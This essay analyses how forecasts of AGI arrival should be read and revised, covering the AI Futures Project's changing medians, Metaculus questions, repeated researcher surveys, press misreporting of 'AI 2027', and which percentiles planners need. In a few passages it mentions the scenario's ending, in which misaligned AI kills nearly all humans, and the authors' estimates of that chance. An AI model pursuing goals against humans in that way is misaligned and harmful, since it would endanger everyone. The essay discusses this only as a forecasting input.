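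A longer window isn't always better, because the milestone can change along the way. Kokotajlo's 2027 date in November 2023 was for automating 99% of the jobs people then did remotely, whereas his January 2026 median was for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. Since August 2026 the group has also assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which can make a median earlier even if the forecaster has learned nothing. It is safer to check whether the forecaster's reasons for each revision account for its size.

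### The revision of November 2026

The largest recent shift followed a METR report of 5 November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning roughly an AI that a company would keep even if it had to fire all its human researchers to do so. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given a 50% chance of that before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

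If the reader's figure of 23% for Kokotajlo in August is right, reaching the bottom of the group's November range of 35–65% would take evidence that is 1.8 times as likely if expert-level AI arrives by the end of 2027 as if it doesn't. Reaching the top would take evidence that is 6.2 times as likely. Neither factor is unreasonably large for a direct measurement of how fast AI is speeding up its own development.

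A consistent forecaster would keep the possible futures that fit the new evidence and discard the others. The group did this with its model and also made several simpler extrapolations. Among the simulated runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the median became later, because the two figures together imply slower growth than most of the first set of runs had. Most of the simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

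However, Kokotajlo's August distribution had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November, and the other members' distributions had given it even less. Filtering therefore keeps only runs that the model had treated as unlikely. After a surprise of that size, a forecaster should suspect the model itself, and the surviving runs may be no better a guide to 2027 than the discarded ones. The group looked for the model's mistakes but came to no strong conclusions. One possible mistake is the lowered estimate of how much AI would speed up research, which was largely why the forecasters had moved the model's dates later in December 2025. Less than a year later, they moved their forecasts earlier because METR had estimated a large speed-up.

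The evidence is also weaker than the size of the revision suggests. METR would not have been surprised by any acceleration from 1.3-fold to threefold, and an acceleration at the low end of that range would differ little from what the model predicted. Outsiders can't check the figure, because Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary, according to Mother Jones. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is very worried, called for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

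Other data from the same autumn point the other way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam compared the forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal use of AI. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's trend implied. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, so both findings may be correct and the companies may differ. In November, a forecaster who gave the two findings equal weight would have moved her date earlier, but by less than three years.

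### Did they update too slowly?

Apart from drift, a consistent forecaster's revisions shouldn't come in long runs in one direction, because she would already have allowed for any news she could see coming. Kokotajlo's published forecast changed eleven times, counting the rough early figures and the slight change of August 2026. The first four changes moved the date earlier, the next four moved it later, and the last three moved it earlier again. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, there would be two or fewer reversals only about 5% of the time.

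This suggests only weakly that he tends to adjust in instalments, because the four moves to later dates all fall within a single year and look like one change of mind reported several times. Drift should also have made moves to later dates somewhat more likely than moves to earlier ones.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz made a related complaint about the reactions to METR's report. He thought the updates went in the right direction, but that many people were correcting an earlier failure to update. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster internal progress for months, so he asked what else anyone had expected METR to find. If he is right, part of the November revision was overdue. He also worried that some people were overreacting, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

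Several other forecasters who have published more than one date also pushed their dates back in 2025 and brought them forward in the first months of 2026. Because forecasters influence one another, these shared revisions are weaker evidence that the news was real than independent revisions would be. Lifland moved partly because of the people around him, and Kokotajlo stated his August 2025 median after a conversation with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. People who talk to each other can all revise in the same month because of one report.

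Some changes in forecasts have no outside cause. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's spring update, a commenter gave his medians, then corrected himself after going through his numbers more carefully, and added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". When a forecaster's median can move by a year just because he thought about it more, a move of a few months between two published dates is weak evidence about AI.

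### Metaculus

Metaculus has asked the same questions for years, which removes the problem of shifting milestones. One is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and a companion question covers the first general AI system, a more demanding milestone.

| Date | Median, weakly general AI | Remaining wait | Median, first general AI | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | 2.7 years | July 2032 | 7.4 years |
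| July 2026 | August 2028 | 2.1 years | October 2032 | 6.2 years |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 0.9 years | November 2030 | 4.0 years |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median date for weakly general AI moved about 16 months later, which looks like a response to bad news. However, the site publishes more than a median, so it is possible to calculate how far the date should have moved just because time passed.

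In February 2025, the middle half of the forecast for weakly general AI ran from 25 December 2025 to 30 March 2032, so the forecasters gave it a 25% chance of arriving within ten months. It didn't arrive in that time. If the probability is spread evenly between the published dates, about 32% of it fell before 20 June 2026. A consistent forecaster's new median would then be the date by which the old forecast gave a 66% chance of arrival (32% plus half of the remaining 68%). That date is in August 2030, or in the spring of 2030 if the probability instead declines gradually over time.

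Metaculus's actual median in June 2026 was 23 June 2028. That was eight months later than its median in February 2025, but drift alone should have moved it later by well over two years. So the forecasters had, on balance, become more confident of early arrival, even though their published date had moved later. By the same calculation, drift should have moved the median about 20 months later between August 2025 and July 2026, but it moved only 16 months.

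The median date for the first general AI system moved only about three months later over those 11 months. With a constant hazard it would have moved 11 months later, so here too the forecasters seem to have shortened their forecast even though their date moved later.

Between July and late October 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI moved almost a year earlier, to September 2027, and the median for general AI moved about two years earlier, to November 2030. The median for weakly general AI was then less than two months from its February 2025 value, so comparing only those two forecasts would hide the changes in between.

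The range around the median also narrowed. The middle half of the forecast for weakly general AI covered 6.3 years in February 2025, 5.4 in June 2026 and 3.1 in October. The AI Futures Project had told a reader to expect such narrowing in its own forecasts. More data should reduce uncertainty on average, but uncertainty might grow if AGI came to look further off, because the probability would be spread over more years.

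The October range, though, begins on 23 September 2026, about a month before the forecast itself. If it is again the middle half, the forecasters were giving a 25% chance to dates that had already passed. Some may think that a qualifying system already exists and only needs someone to test and announce it, as the question requires. Others may not have returned to the site to update their forecasts. If all of that 25% is out of date, removing it moves the median from September 2027 to about October 2028.

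The number of people forecasting on the question also grew, from 1,523 in February 2025 to about 1,800 in October 2026. If the site weighted everyone equally and all the newcomers expected AGI very early, they could have brought the February median forward by about eight months without anyone else changing their mind. The true effect is surely smaller, but a shift of a few months in a pooled median may reflect a change in who is forecasting.

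One of Metaculus's median dates has also already passed without the event. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than the forecasters' median in early 2020. That January passed with the question still open. This is not a serious failure, since about half of a well-calibrated forecaster's median dates should pass without the event. The earlier move of 25 years is much harder to reconcile with a consistent forecaster. Either the news of those years was extraordinary or the early 2020 forecast was badly wrong.

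### Asking the same researchers twice

Surveys usually question different people each time. But in 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted all 352 machine-learning researchers who had estimated in a 2016 survey when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Of the 84 who replied, 49 gave answers that the team could match to their earlier ones.

The median forecast of these 49 people moved from 2062 to 2076 in about 3.3 years, or more than four years later per year. The team's main 2019 survey, with forecasts from 289 other researchers, gave 2060, compared with 2058 in the full 2016 survey. By this comparison, the date moved later by 0.6 years per year, which is ordinary drift for someone who expects the hazard to rise slowly.

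Neither comparison is conclusive. The panel has the better design, because the same people answered the same question in the same form, but with only 49 people, the 14-year shift was not statistically significant. In the larger comparison, both the people and the question changed. The 2019 question asked about machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker paid to do them. The 2016 milestone was harder, because it covered every task and required machines to be cheaper as well as better. If opinion had stayed the same, the 2019 question should therefore have produced an earlier date. The date was slightly later, which suggests that the researchers had become somewhat more pessimistic about the speed of progress, as the panel had.

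Their answers about nearer milestones moved in the opposite direction. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they expected it by 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the new language models of those years may have been the reason. It is strange that the same news would move the forecast for a bestseller 25 years earlier but leave the forecast for automating nearly all work unchanged. One explanation is that most respondents had thought about the distant milestone only while answering the question.

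The effect of question wording supports this. The team gave some respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the years, such as how long until the chance reaches 50%. It gave others fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked for the probabilities. Respondents who answered with years gave timelines 57% shorter. If the fixed-period questions produced a median wait of 40 years, the fixed-probability questions would produce about 17. That 23-year gap is much larger than three years of drift, so two surveys are comparable only if both used the same mix of questions.

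### When does a repeated "soon" become wrong?

The long-running joke that AGI is always twenty years away doesn't describe surveys accurately. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19 surveys on the subject, the first from 1972, and reported that every combined forecast was for some time after 2030. Most fell between 2035 and 2050, and those from surveys since 2016 were mostly between 2040 and 2070. If the 1972 survey is included in that account, its respondents were looking almost sixty years ahead.

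The joke also treats a constant wait as absurd, although Carl's is perfectly consistent. He could still be mistaken about the yearly chance, and every empty year counts against him a little. If someone always gives a median wait of w years, the chance she assigns to t years without AGI is

(1/2)^(t ÷ w)

If a forecaster had kept her median date for AGI twenty years away ever since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the formula would give a 9% chance of the 70 years without AGI that followed. Either she has been unlucky or her yearly chance is too high, but a 9% result doesn't refute her. The evidence is much stronger against someone who kept a one-year median for ten years. Ten years without AGI had a 0.1% chance under that forecast and a 50% chance under a constant ten-year median, which makes them about 500 times as likely under the longer median.

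Many complaints about repeated predictions concern much shorter periods. Suppose the head of an AI company says that AGI is two and a half years away, and says it again 20 months later. The repetition is only weak evidence against him, though a listener may feel it proves him wrong. He gave a 63% chance that AGI would not arrive in those 20 months, while the rival with the ten-year median gave 89%, so the evidence favours the rival by a factor of only 1.4. Kokotajlo's record from December 2022 to January 2026 gives a similar result. A person who kept AGI 4.7 years away throughout would have given a 63% chance that it would not arrive in those three years. To refute a forecaster who keeps giving the same wait, critics need a record several times as long as that wait.

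This assumes that the speaker is giving a median. If he means that AGI will almost certainly arrive within two and a half years, he is making a much stronger claim, and he is wrong if it hasn't arrived by then. The difference matters for Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers the prediction unlikely to come true, but gives the company some credit for making it and tries to define it well enough for events to prove it right or wrong. It also wishes that Anthropic had predicted what would happen on the way to powerful AI. Dated predictions of that kind would have let observers judge the forecast well before 2027. With only the final date, they have to wait for it to pass, and if it was a median, even a miss would be weak evidence against the forecast.

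## How do listeners understand a stated median?

What people thought a date meant affects whether they see the forecast as failed when that date passes without AGI. In the best-documented misunderstanding, many readers of *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, took the year in the title as the authors' prediction, although none of the authors had 2027 as their median.

When the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In the story, AI becomes superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, around the end of 2027. In the ending the authors thought more likely of the two, AI kills nearly all humans in 2030.

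Scott Alexander, a co-author, announced the scenario in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He asked whether the group really thought things would move this fast and answered "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working on the scenario. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a 20% chance of things going that fast or faster.

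Readers who saw only the scenario's front page got less help. There, Kokotajlo and colleagues called the story their "best guess". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quotes the page's first footnote, where they explained that their medians were somewhat later and that the story showed "something like our mode". The commenter thought, without having checked, that Kokotajlo's own median of 2028 did not appear there.

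### What the newspapers got wrong

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a new model with later dates. In January, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for the end of humanity. The Project published a correction the same month. It objected to articles in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, the Daily Mirror and the business magazine Inc, and sorted their mistakes into three kinds.

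One mistake, which the group attributed to the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror, was to imply that the authors had been confident about 2027. Inc's article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), opens with the claim that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. This misstates both his confidence and the story. In April 2027 the story's AI is not yet superintelligent, and the deaths come three years later, and only in one of the endings.

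The charge is less fair to the Guardian. Its article *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* (2026) notes that the group had called 2027 a "most likely" guess and that some members had longer timelines. It also quotes Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication. But it opens by saying that he has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", and it compares the new date for autonomous coding, the early 2030s, with 2027. A reader could easily conclude that 2027 had been his forecast. The phrase "most likely year" may add to the confusion, because it sounds as if the event is likely to happen that year.

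The group accused every outlet except Inc of comparing its old mode with a new date of a different kind. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, for instance, correctly describes 2027 as the group's most likely year but compares it with 2034, the new model's date for superintelligence, which came from a single run with every input set to its median. Such a comparison can show a delay even if nobody has changed their mind, since Kokotajlo's mode and median in January 2026 were more than two years apart.

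The table compares the forecasts of April 2025 with those of January 2026. The last column is calculated, and medians given only as a year are treated as the middle of that year.

| What is compared | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
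| The scenario's year and the new model's date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

Both men had moved their dates later, so the newspapers were right about the direction. But the comparison in the last row makes Kokotajlo's change look almost three times as large as the change in his median. Up to nine months of each man's delay could also be drift, since that much time had passed without AGI. The Independent reported a delay of "about" three years, although its own two dates for superintelligence are seven years apart. The three years probably come from the group's comparison of its old and new models.

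The remaining mistake was to treat Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view. The new model's website let visitors choose the inputs, but it opened with Lifland's median values until after the articles appeared. The group found this mistake in the same four newspapers. The clearest example is in Inc, which the group did not list for this mistake. Its article says Kokotajlo himself forecast superintelligence for 2034. Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo did, so when a reporter measured the change from Kokotajlo's date to Lifland's, part of it was a disagreement between the two people.

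The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame. It called the comparison of modes and medians "tricky" because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Although the website had already stated whose settings it used, the group changed the default to Kokotajlo's. In the comments on the correction, the group reported that it had written to the contact address of each publication. Only one publication replied, and it denied any error in its article.

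These articles prove that journalists make such mistakes, but not how often other readers do. The group listed only coverage it objected to, and newspapers have reasons to prefer one dramatic date. Still, some readers who aren't journalists have the same confusion. On the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who had just praised Ord's explanation of Kokotajlo's distribution asked why Kokotajlo, whose median was about 2031, hadn't called his story "AI 2031".

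### Did the title invite the mistake?

One critic on LessWrong thought the authors had traded their credibility in 2027 for short-term attention, and that this hurt people who had been more careful. Kokotajlo answered that the group would probably have picked another title if the critic had objected in time, since it had interviewed the critic for advice early in the project. The authors had surveyed themselves to help choose the title, and Kokotajlo's first two choices also contained "2027". In hindsight he thinks only his third, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better.

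Other participants were not convinced that it would have been. One pointed out that only about seven paragraphs of the scenario describe superintelligence, while almost all the rest is about when powerful AI arrives. Another argued that the title hardly matters, because nobody will hold the year against the authors if AI has plainly become extraordinary by the end of 2027, and "AI 2029" would have served them no better if it hasn't. That argument doesn't cover the cases where AGI arrives in 2028 or 2029, in which a title set two years later would have made a difference.

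A title can only name the year in which the story takes place, so the more basic dispute is about which year to choose. The forum reader who had asked about "AI 2031" found it slightly disingenuous to use the most likely year instead of one nearer the medians. He worried that once 2027 had passed, the public would dismiss the authors as always wrong. Lifland replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started and that moving a nearly finished draft by a year would have been a lot of work. The story was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, and Lifland thought it better to give one person the final say than to design it by committee. He considers it acceptable to use the most likely year if it lies between roughly the 15% and 85% dates and the authors are open about it. He later added that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a year between his view and Kokotajlo's.

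Alexander describes 2027 as about the 20% date, so it meets Lifland's numerical condition. It is harder to judge whether the authors were open enough. They disclosed the difference in a footnote, a blog post and interviews, all less visible than the title, though at least one of the newspapers they later corrected had understood it.

Detailed scenarios also tend to run early for a reason unrelated to publicity. Another commenter compared *AI 2027* to planning a project. The steps you list may add up to four months, but you would sensibly expect the project to take six, because something usually goes wrong even though no particular delay is likely enough to list. Lifland described a similar difficulty in *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the most likely outcome for the next month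 will never include it, although it has a two-thirds chance of happening within three years.

When AGI is thought to be a few years away, a breakthrough can bring it forward by only a few years, but a war or strict regulation could delay it by decades. So in a story where everything goes roughly to plan, AGI will usually arrive before the author's median date, and a reader can't work out the median from the story's date.

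The strongest argument for choosing an early year is that people should hear about a serious danger even if it is less than 50% likely to come so soon. On this view, a scenario set in 2031 would have been closer to the medians but less useful as a warning. Lifland told Filan that many readers had updated in the right direction, towards thinking that AGI could come quickly. He also said that the name had contributed to more focus on dates than the group had anticipated. Some readers concentrated on exactly 2027, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the median.

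A critic of this strategy, writing on LessWrong, doubted that most people can use a 10% chance of disaster. He thought they either dismiss it because 10% is small or treat it as certain because the consequences are so serious. A vivid story, in his view, would move them straight from dismissing the disaster to treating it as certain. He expected that by 2028 the public would either have forgotten *AI 2027* or be citing it as a reason to ignore other warnings.

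He had no data, but Inc's article fits his description. Alexander's figure gives roughly a 20% chance of AI developing as fast as in the story. Lifland told Filan that many of the authors put the chance of misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with those of humans) killing everyone at close to 50%. Together these figures put the chance of extinction on the story's schedule, which Inc reported as a prediction, at about 10% at most, even before allowing for the possibility that developers succeed in aligning the AI.

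In 2025 the group considered renaming the scenario, but thought this would have significant drawbacks and would only repeat a point it had made from the beginning. It preferred to publish several scenarios with different dates, and was planning one called "AI 2032", set around Lifland's median at the time.

### "Four years" and "three to five years"

Ord thinks a single number misleads people even when everyone reports it accurately. His example was Kokotajlo's January 2026 distribution, which had a median about four years away. He argued that almost everyone who heard "4 years" would understand something like "between 3 and 5 years".

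If he is right, listeners would have in mind a period in which Kokotajlo thought AGI was unlikely to arrive. Three to five years from January 2026 is January 2029 to January 2031. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AGI would arrive before then and a 50% chance that it would arrive by December 2030, which leaves only about 22% for the period itself. Listeners would be ignoring the chance that AGI comes earlier and the almost 50% chance that it comes later or never.

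The same calculation can be done for the invented forecasters with a median ten years away. If listeners widen the range in proportion, they will hear "ten years" as seven and a half to twelve and a half years. Nora gives AGI a 39% chance of arriving in that period, Rita 34%, Carl 17% and Una 13%. Even Nora, who has a fairly definite date in mind, thinks AGI will probably arrive outside it.

A commenter made much the same complaint in an older forum discussion. He thought a single year gives the false impression of a narrow bell curve. If someone's 10% date is 2030, her median 2100 and her 90% date the year 3000, he considered it completely misleading to tell people that AI will come in 2100. He compared this to a life expectancy of 75 years, which he took to mean that half of people die before 75. Another participant pointed out that life expectancy is a mean. For men, according to figures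 quoted in the discussion, the mean is 76, the median is just past 80 and the most common age at death is 86. The commenter had mistaken a mean for a median in a very familiar statistic, even though he was criticising careless summaries.

Listeners who picture a narrow bell curve will also misread later revisions. They in effect assume that every forecaster's median moves like Nora's, by only about one year if five years pass without AGI. When Carl moves his median by five years over the same period, they will think he has lost confidence, although his original forecast implied that change.

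Ord suspects that some apparent disagreements about timelines come from people describing different parts of the same distribution. The forecaster in the first section's table gives a 17% chance that AGI arrives in the years 2027 to 2029 and a 20% chance that it arrives in the years 2037 to 2046. She can truthfully warn that AGI may arrive within three years, and also say that it is more likely to arrive in the decade after 2036 than in the next three years. If these statements were reported separately, they would seem to come from two people who disagree.

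He also thinks that, while academics may hope people will treat a publicly named year as a median, most people treat it as the moment when they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened. A forecaster who gave even odds of the event happening by that year then appears to have promised that it would.

Ord offers these claims as observations and gives no measurements. They are plausible, and the press coverage fits the claim about deadlines, since reporters treated 2027 as a commitment. But 2027 was a mode, so the coverage does not show what range of years people infer from a median. A direct test would give one group a stated median and another group the median plus the 10% and 90% dates, then ask both which arrival dates would surprise them.

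Even if Ord is right about single years, listeners may not welcome a range. One forum member used to tell friends that AI catastrophe could well come between 2030 and 2040, and got the impression that most found this uselessly vague. This is one person's experience, but it helps explain why forecasters who know the limits of a single year still give one.

### After the date has passed

A forecaster who states a median date gives a 50% chance that the date will pass without AGI, which limits how much its passing can count against her. Suppose a rival had been certain that AGI would not arrive by then. The rival gave the outcome 100% and she gave it 50%, so the evidence favours the rival by a factor of two, the largest factor possible. A listener who had trusted them equally should now give her view a probability of one third. If the rival had given a 75% chance of no AGI, the factor would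 be only 1.5.

Someone who heard the median as a deadline would see the result very differently. If he thinks she was 95% sure that AGI would arrive by the date, the factor can be as high as 20, and his trust in her could fall from one half to less than 5%. The forecast and the facts about AI are the same in both cases, but his misunderstanding makes the date passing without AGI look ten times as damaging.

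The end of 2027 was not a median date in the authors' April 2025 forecasts. If there was about an 80% chance of things going more slowly than in the story, reaching 2028 without AGI would count against those forecasts by a factor of at most 1.25. It would count more against the group's forecast from November 2026, which gave a 35–65% chance of expert-level AI before 2028. The factor would be at most 1.5 for someone at the lower end of that range, who gave a 65% chance that it would not arrive by then, and at most 2.9 for someone at the upper end. Some people wrongly took 2027 as the group's median in 2025, but it would have been roughly correct by the end of 2026.

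That later forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments or companies do so during 2027, the year could end without expert-level AI and leave the forecast largely untested. Critics would then have to check whether the assumption held before counting the date as a miss.

Several median dates that pass without the event are stronger evidence against a forecaster's medians than one. Suppose she gives medians for five unrelated events, and none happens by its date. She gave this outcome a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%. A rival who gave each event a 20% chance of happening by its date gave the outcome 33%, so it favours the rival by a factor of about ten. For AGI alone, a run of such dates has to come from one forecaster who states a new median each time the old one passes. If her later medians follow from her original distribution, the chance of three such dates in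 a row under that distribution is 12.5%.

Forecasters who name the same year may be relying on the same evidence, so their misses should not be counted as independent. Anthropic's official prediction and *AI 2027* both pointed to 2027, and if that year passes without AGI, the public may count two failures. Had both been medians based on entirely separate evidence, the chance of both dates passing would have been 25%. But the forecasters were watching the same AI systems improve, and if they relied on exactly the same evidence, the chance was 50% and two misses are no stronger evidence against their forecasts than one.

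The public may judge a forecast before its date arrives. In 2025 a reader of *AI 2027* warned its authors that some people would present any later date as backing out of the prediction and as proof that AI doesn't work, and the authors shared the worry. The following January, with almost two years of the scenario's period left, Inc wrote that they were "going back on their predictions". The Guardian wrote in its article on the new dates that some doubts seemed to be surfacing about whether AGI was near. A forecaster who changes her median as the evidence requires can therefore lose trust twice, first when she announces the change and again when the original date passes.

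Ord expects some of this in 2027, because many people heard of the scenario and many outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. He thinks the damage may spread to the wider AI risk community, including people who never named a year. On LessWrong, another participant defended naming early dates publicly. He argued that people who believe AGI is close should say so loudly, partly so that others can correct them if it doesn't come. Others can do this only if they know what probability the forecaster gave to the date.

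## What should a forecaster state besides the median?

Forecasters and their readers have proposed supplementing or replacing the median with an earlier date, a set of dates, the chance of AGI in the next few years, the whole distribution, or a plain sentence. The table gives the figures that three of the invented forecasters would publish at the end of 2026.

| | Nora (normal) | Carl (constant hazard) | Una (unknown rate) |
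|---|---|---|---|
| 10% date | February 2031 | July 2028 | February 2028 |
| 25% date | November 2033 | February 2031 | May 2030 |
| Median | February 2037 | End of 2036 | End of 2036 |
| 75% date | June 2040 | End of 2046 | End of 2056 |
| 90% date | June 2043 | March 2060 | End of 2116 |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2029 | 6% | 19% | 23% |

Una's and Nora's medians are within two months of each other, but Una's probability of AGI by the end of 2029 is almost four times Nora's.

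### Which date does a planner need?

Someone preparing for AGI has to choose a date to be ready by, and the best choice depends on how bad it is to be early or late. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out the general result. If each day late is as bad as each day early, the planner should choose the median. Moving the date back by a day means being early by one day less if AGI arrives after it, but late by one day more if AGI arrives before it, so the best date is the one that AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after.

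Now suppose each year of being late costs L times as much as each year of being early. If F is the chance that AGI arrives before the chosen date, the planner should stop where

L × F = 1 − F, which gives F = 1 ÷ (1 + L)

Two ministries that both accept Carl's forecast may still need to be ready by different dates. If being late is three times as bad as being early for the first, F is 25% and it should be ready by February 2031. If being late is nine times as bad for the second, F is 10% and it should be ready by July 2028. Neither should aim for the forecast's median, the end of 2036.

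This assumes that the damage grows with every year of delay. If AGI could kill everyone, being unprepared by one day might be as bad as being unprepared by ten years. Suppose a safeguard costs the same amount each year until AGI arrives, and not having it on that day causes a loss D times as large as the yearly cost. Waiting a year saves that year's cost but risks the loss if AGI arrives that year, so waiting makes sense only while the yearly chance of AGI is below about 1/D. If D is 20, a planner who accepts Carl's forecast should start at once, while one who accepts Nora's should wait until the middle of 2031. If D is 10, Carl's forecast never justifies the safeguard, because his yearly chance is below 10% and never rises. This planner needs the yearly chance, which no percentile date can replace.

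Other decisions depend on the chance of AGI within a particular period. Ord thinks a book takes about five years from planning to having an effect. He gives AI about a one in five chance of transforming the world before then, so he estimates that a new book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. With Carl's forecast it would keep 71%, and with Nora's 86%.

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives the example that, in AI safety, policy work inside AI companies can matter even if AGI is very close, while building up a career or a community brings benefits later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighting the probability of each scenario by how much good the work would do in it. Two people with the same distribution can therefore reasonably plan for different dates.

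### The 10% date as the headline

*AGI x-risk timelines* (Colbourn, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that people should lead with the 10% date instead of the median. Colbourn thought the 10% date should be the deadline for making AGI safe because the whole world is at stake. He adapted an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, arguing that if there were a 10% chance of aliens landing in the next 10 to 15 years, humanity would be doing far more to prepare than it was doing about AGI.

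Colbourn's *AI Risk timelines* (January 2026) repeated the argument and put the 10% date in that same year. His deadline was now for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI. He took the date from the lower end of an 80% interval that pooled forecasts from Metaculus and two prediction markets, Manifold and Kalshi. He acknowledged that other forecasts put the 10% date in 2027, but thought this made the situation only slightly less urgent.

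Most of the objections concerned the number. In the comments on *AGI x-risk timelines*, one reader asked for evidence that experts agreed on a 10% chance within ten years. Colbourn cited an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, of more than 10% within 14 years. The reader replied that this was a longer period and that one person's estimate wasn't a consensus. Colbourn estimated that it implied 6 or 7% within ten years and said the lower figure wouldn't change what he did. His conversion is reasonable. If the chance within 14 years is exactly 10%, a constant hazard gives 7.2% within ten years, and a hazard that rises in proportion to time gives 5.2%.

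The main objection to *AI Risk timelines* was about the milestone. A commenter pointed out that the Metaculus question on weakly general AI only requires a system to pass a conversation test, solve language puzzles, do school mathematics and play an old video game. He argued that a developer could train one system on just those tasks, and that it wouldn't be dangerous. Colbourn answered that the system must be unified, which would make it general enough to do much else. Another commenter put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than one in 10,000. Someone who believes that could accept Colbourn's argument for the 10% date and still see no emergency.

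The dispute about the milestone affects an early percentile more than a median. Suppose 12% of the forecasters on a site are sure that a qualifying system will appear within months because they read the question loosely, while the other 88% are sure that none will appear before 2030. The site's combined 10% date would then be only months away. Removing the 12% would move that date past 2030 but make the median only slightly later.

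A 10% date is also hard to use as a public headline. Carl's is always a year and a half away. If AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2036 and he had announced a new date each time the last one passed, six dates would have passed. Listeners who took each date as a prediction that AGI would arrive by then would count six failures, although he had given each a 90% chance of passing without AGI. Each passed date would also be weak evidence against his forecast, since even a rival forecast that gave AGI no chance of arriving by that date would gain on his by a factor of only 1.11. A 10% date is good for setting a deadline for preparations, but anyone who repeats it should include the percentage.

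### The chance within the next few years

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks people spend too much effort on moderate differences between medians. In his view, medians of 15 and 6 years away don't call for very different strategies, but raising the estimated chance of fully automated AI research within three years from 20% to 50% could justify a substantial change.

Differences in medians and differences in near-term chances are connected, but less closely than one might expect. With a constant hazard, a 15-year median implies a 13% chance of AGI within three years, and a 6-year median implies 29%. That 16-point gap is about half the gap that Greenblatt thinks should change strategy. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises in proportion to time, the same medians imply 3% and 16%. A planner who cares about the next three years should therefore ask forecasters directly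 for the chance of AGI in that period.

In a reply to Greenblatt, a writer who wants to develop reproductive technology to raise human intelligence disagreed about the longer run. The technology would take decades to help, and he said that funders had turned the work down because AGI was coming too soon. He argued that it matters a great deal to them whether the chance of AGI within 20 years is 90% or 40%. This seems right, and it limits Greenblatt's claim to people whose work produces results quickly. Greenblatt noted that someone who expects AGI to follow from a single sudden advance might never have much confidence in a two-year timeline until it was too late. He thought such a person should argue that AGI is dangerous without relying on dates.

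Stating the chance for a moving period, such as "the next three years", also avoids some of the confusion about drift. Carl would say 19% at the end of 2026 and, if AGI hadn't arrived and he had seen no other news, 19% again at the end of 2031, though his median would have moved five years. Nora would go from 6% to 22%, and Una from 23% to 17%. The figure changes only if the forecaster thinks AGI has become more or less likely to arrive soon, which is what most listeners want to know. But a three-year figure leaves out everything beyond those three years.

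### Two dates, five dates or the whole curve

Like the 10% dates compared earlier, a 25% date can show whether the hazard is rising or falling. With a constant hazard, the wait to the 25% date is 0.42 times the wait to the median.

In a comment on Ord's essay about timelines in 2026, Greenblatt gave fully automated AI research about a 25% chance within 2.5 years and 50% within 5. A constant hazard with the same median would give 29% within 2.5 years, so his hazard rises slightly. The average yearly chance, if it hasn't happened yet, is 10.9% in the first half of the period and 15% in the second.

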